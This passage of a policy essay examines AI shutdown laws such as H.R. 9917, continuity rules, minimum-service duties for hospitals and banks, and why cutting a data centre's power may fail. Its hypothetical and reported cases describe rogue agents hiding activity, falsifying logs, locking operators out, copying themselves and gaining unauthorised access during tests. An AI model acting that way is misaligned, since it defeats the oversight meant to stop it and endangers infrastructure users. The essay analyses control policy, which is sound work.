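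IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports on the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan US bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. The bill is meant to create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Such standards could affect deployers much more directly than H.R. 9917 would. A standard for identifying agents might also help a firm find unregistered agents missing from its dependency map.

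### What continuity rules require of deployers

A government order could take an important AI system away from a company without warning, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that the company would need a second system ready to take over. Banks, hospitals and utilities already have to plan for failures of other kinds:

| Rules | Who follows them | What they cover |
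|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals and other health organisations | Data backups, disaster recovery, and protecting patients' data during an emergency |
| FFIEC handbook on business continuity | US banks and their examiners | Continuity plans and recovery targets |
| NERC standards CIP-008 and CIP-009 | North American electricity companies | Responding to cyber incidents and recovering computer systems |
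| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU banks, insurers and payment firms | Continuity tests and plans for leaving IT suppliers |

Perez finds that none of the three American sets of rules requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The rules rely largely on recovery objectives. A bank might aim to have payment screening running again within four hours, which it could do by repairing the system or starting a copy elsewhere. That works after a fire or a server failure, but after a government shutdown order every copy would be off and a restart would be unlawful. A second AI model could also count as a backup, although it might stop at the same time as the first.

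DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer because it requires financial firms to plan for the loss of a supplier. If an IT service supports an important function, the firm needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the firm's business or its customers. It must also keep a register of its IT suppliers, including subcontractors behind important functions. If the payments firm were in the EU, the register might have shown that its identity-check service used the same model as its own agents.

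But exit plans are designed for an orderly departure. DORA requires contracts for important services to provide a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the firm moves, and a mass shutdown allows no such period. A plan to change AI providers over six months may be useless in a government-ordered shutdown, even if it prepares the firm well for a contract dispute. A firm could make its regular continuity tests more useful by adding a scenario in which every AI provider stops without notice and stays off for a week.

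### A duty to maintain a minimum service

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to the people they serve to maintain a minimum service while AI is interrupted. The authority that supervises AI would need its own plan for working without the systems it had ordered others to stop.

Such a duty could end the deadlock described earlier, in which firms skip fallbacks because they expect no shutdown, and the lack of fallbacks makes a shutdown too costly to order. Whether the duty would be worth the money depends on who has to comply. In that invented example, fallbacks cost each of 1,000 firms $50,000 a year and cut the cost of a shutdown from $1 billion to $200 million. The government received one warning every ten years, and ignoring it had an expected cost of $640 million.

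Suppose 200 of the firms provide essential services and would suffer $800 million of the $1 billion in losses. Their fallbacks cost $100,000 a year each and prevent 80% of those losses.

| Expected cost over ten years | No duty | Duty on all 1,000 firms | Duty on the 200 essential firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | None | $500 million | $200 million |
| One shutdown | None | $200 million | $360 million |
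| Harm a shutdown would have prevented | $640 million | None | None |
| Total | $640 million | $700 million | $560 million |

Requiring fallbacks, whether at every firm or only at the essential ones, makes a shutdown cheap enough for the government to act on the warning. But only the narrower duty saves more than it costs. Fallbacks also help in ordinary outages, and the wider duty would break even if they saved the 1,000 firms a total of $6 million a year that way.

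A small clinic might object that it can't afford standby pharmacists for a shutdown that may never happen. Regulators could let clinics share staff, though each clinic would get less help if all of them needed it at once. Alternatively, the government could pay part of the cost, since much of the benefit goes to the public. A more difficult objection is that working without AI may be more dangerous than switching to another provider's model, especially if the staff are out of practice. The duty should therefore require organisations to be able to work without AI, but let them use another model when a safe one is available.

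#### The precedent of banks' resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, showing how each bank could fail without bringing down the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can jointly reject a plan and restrict the business of a bank that doesn't fix it. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo failed to correct all the faults in its plan, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it did.

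Hospitals and utilities could file similar plans for working without AI, and a regulator could reject any plan that failed a drill. Without that power, an organisation might copy a standard document and never test it. Writing and reviewing the plans would be expensive, and some banks' plans have run to thousands of pages, so a shorter plan with a yearly drill would probably be better value.

Even a good plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS, partly because they feared that using the plan would unsettle the markets. Officials might similarly hesitate to shut down agents even after every hospital had passed its drill. A hospital planning for a mass shutdown also has to assume that neighbouring hospitals are in trouble too, whereas a bank's plan deals mainly with its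 own failure.

### Why US authorities can't count on cutting the power

If an AI company can't or won't stop a dangerous system, the government might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Brown University report *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough.

They describe a ladder of six responses, with the most costly and least precise at the end:

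| Response | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the activity | The system hides it, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | They miss one of its connections, or the legal authority is unsuitable or untested |
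| Cut the grid connection | Backup power keeps the data centre running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, since officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a greater emergency. In their hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer can't intervene because its licence left it no control over the firm's copy.

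H.R. 9917 might not help here, because the firm probably earns too little to be covered and the developer has nothing to switch off. DHS might be able to write rules requiring developers to keep some control over the copies they license, but the bill doesn't give it power over data centres as such, or over electricity companies.

Backup power is the main physical obstacle to stopping an agent by cutting its electricity. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own power. Operators install generators and batteries to protect their customers from outages, and the same equipment would keep a rogue agent running. A clinic on the same circuit without a generator would lose power. A power cut could therefore do more harm than it prevents, even if the danger is certain.

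The authorities would also need somebody to turn off the backup power, and an operator willing to do that could instead switch off the right servers and leave its other customers running. If the operator refused, Colgan and colleagues think the authorities would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. Governments that want this option therefore need to settle in advance who would carry out an order, and Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide.

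### The debate over kill-switch laws

In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a kill switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They imagine a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers, then attacks air traffic control and the power grid. They would prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience.

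Both of Perez's requirements have some merit. Perez wants the stopping mechanism to work independently of the agent, because a switch is useless if the agent can lock people out of it. Perez would also require every stop command to carry proof of who sent it and of the sender's authority, because a criminal or hostile state that could trigger the switch could cause a mass shutdown on purpose.

The risk of malicious shutdowns matters less when each shutdown does less collateral damage. Suppose any shutdown costs $2 billion, and a justified one also prevents $8 billion of harm, for a net gain of $6 billion. A kill switch is then worth having as long as malicious shutdowns are less than three times as common as justified ones. If fallbacks cut the cost of each shutdown to $400 million, that limit rises to 19 times. Lawmakers can therefore pursue both a kill switch and the resilience that Bambauer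 and Nguyen recommend, since resilience would make the switch safer.

Under H.R. 9917, DHS would send a shutdown order to a company, whose staff could check that it was genuine before carrying it out. The bill doesn't give the government a way to shut systems down itself. Providers can already withdraw their models within hours, so the bill would add less risk than its name suggests, unless DHS's rules led every company to build the same remote shutdown mechanism.

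Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would use its own emergency power. But it leaves the Commerce Department's export controls in place, so a second department could still order a withdrawal without following the bill's rules on notice and appeals. Perez adds that a June 2026 executive order divided AI security tasks among five officials without putting any of them in charge. This is a practical problem for a hospital, which has to know whom to warn if a shutdown would endanger its patients.

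The sponsors made their case before these criticisms appeared, but some of it is relevant. In his office's announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. The announcement also describes the use of an export law in June as awkward. Lieu's argument is a fair answer to the complaint about unclear authority, provided the new power replaces improvised ones instead of adding to them.

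Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets. The comparison works for a deployer that stops its own agents, but an order against a model can stop the agents of every customer, including a hospital's.

Supporters also cite recent incidents. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a republished opinion article, notes that Anthropic found three cases since April in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests. Such cases strengthen the argument for being able to stop a model, but they don't address the objection that stopping it could damage infrastructure. The sponsors could answer that objection by extending the bill's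 clause on critical infrastructure to emergency orders.

### Judging a shutdown law by its collateral cost

The questions below apply to any shutdown law, with H.R. 9917 as an example. Adding an expiry date would probably be the improvement to the bill with the fewest drawbacks, because it wouldn't delay an urgent shutdown.

| Question | H.R. 9917 | A stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must whoever orders the stop weigh its collateral cost? | Only when writing general rules | Yes, in each order, including harm to people who don't use the system |
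| Can the order spare safe uses? | Yes, by account, user or pattern of use | It must use the narrowest measure likely to work |
| Do essential services get a warning? | Notice where practicable, perhaps after the stop | Advance notice unless the danger is too urgent, which suppliers must pass on |
| Does the order expire? | No | Yes, unless the government shows again that it is necessary |
| Who decides on a restart, and on what evidence? | The bill doesn't say | The order names the person and the conditions |
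| Who can challenge the order? | The company that received it | Essential services too, with a decision before serious harm begins |
| Must essential services be able to work without AI? | No | Yes, at a minimum level that they test every year |
| Can the authorities carry out the order if the company can't? | The bill doesn't provide for this | A plan agreed in advance with clouds and data centres |
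| Does anybody measure the damage afterwards? | No | A public estimate of the cost, including harm to bystanders |
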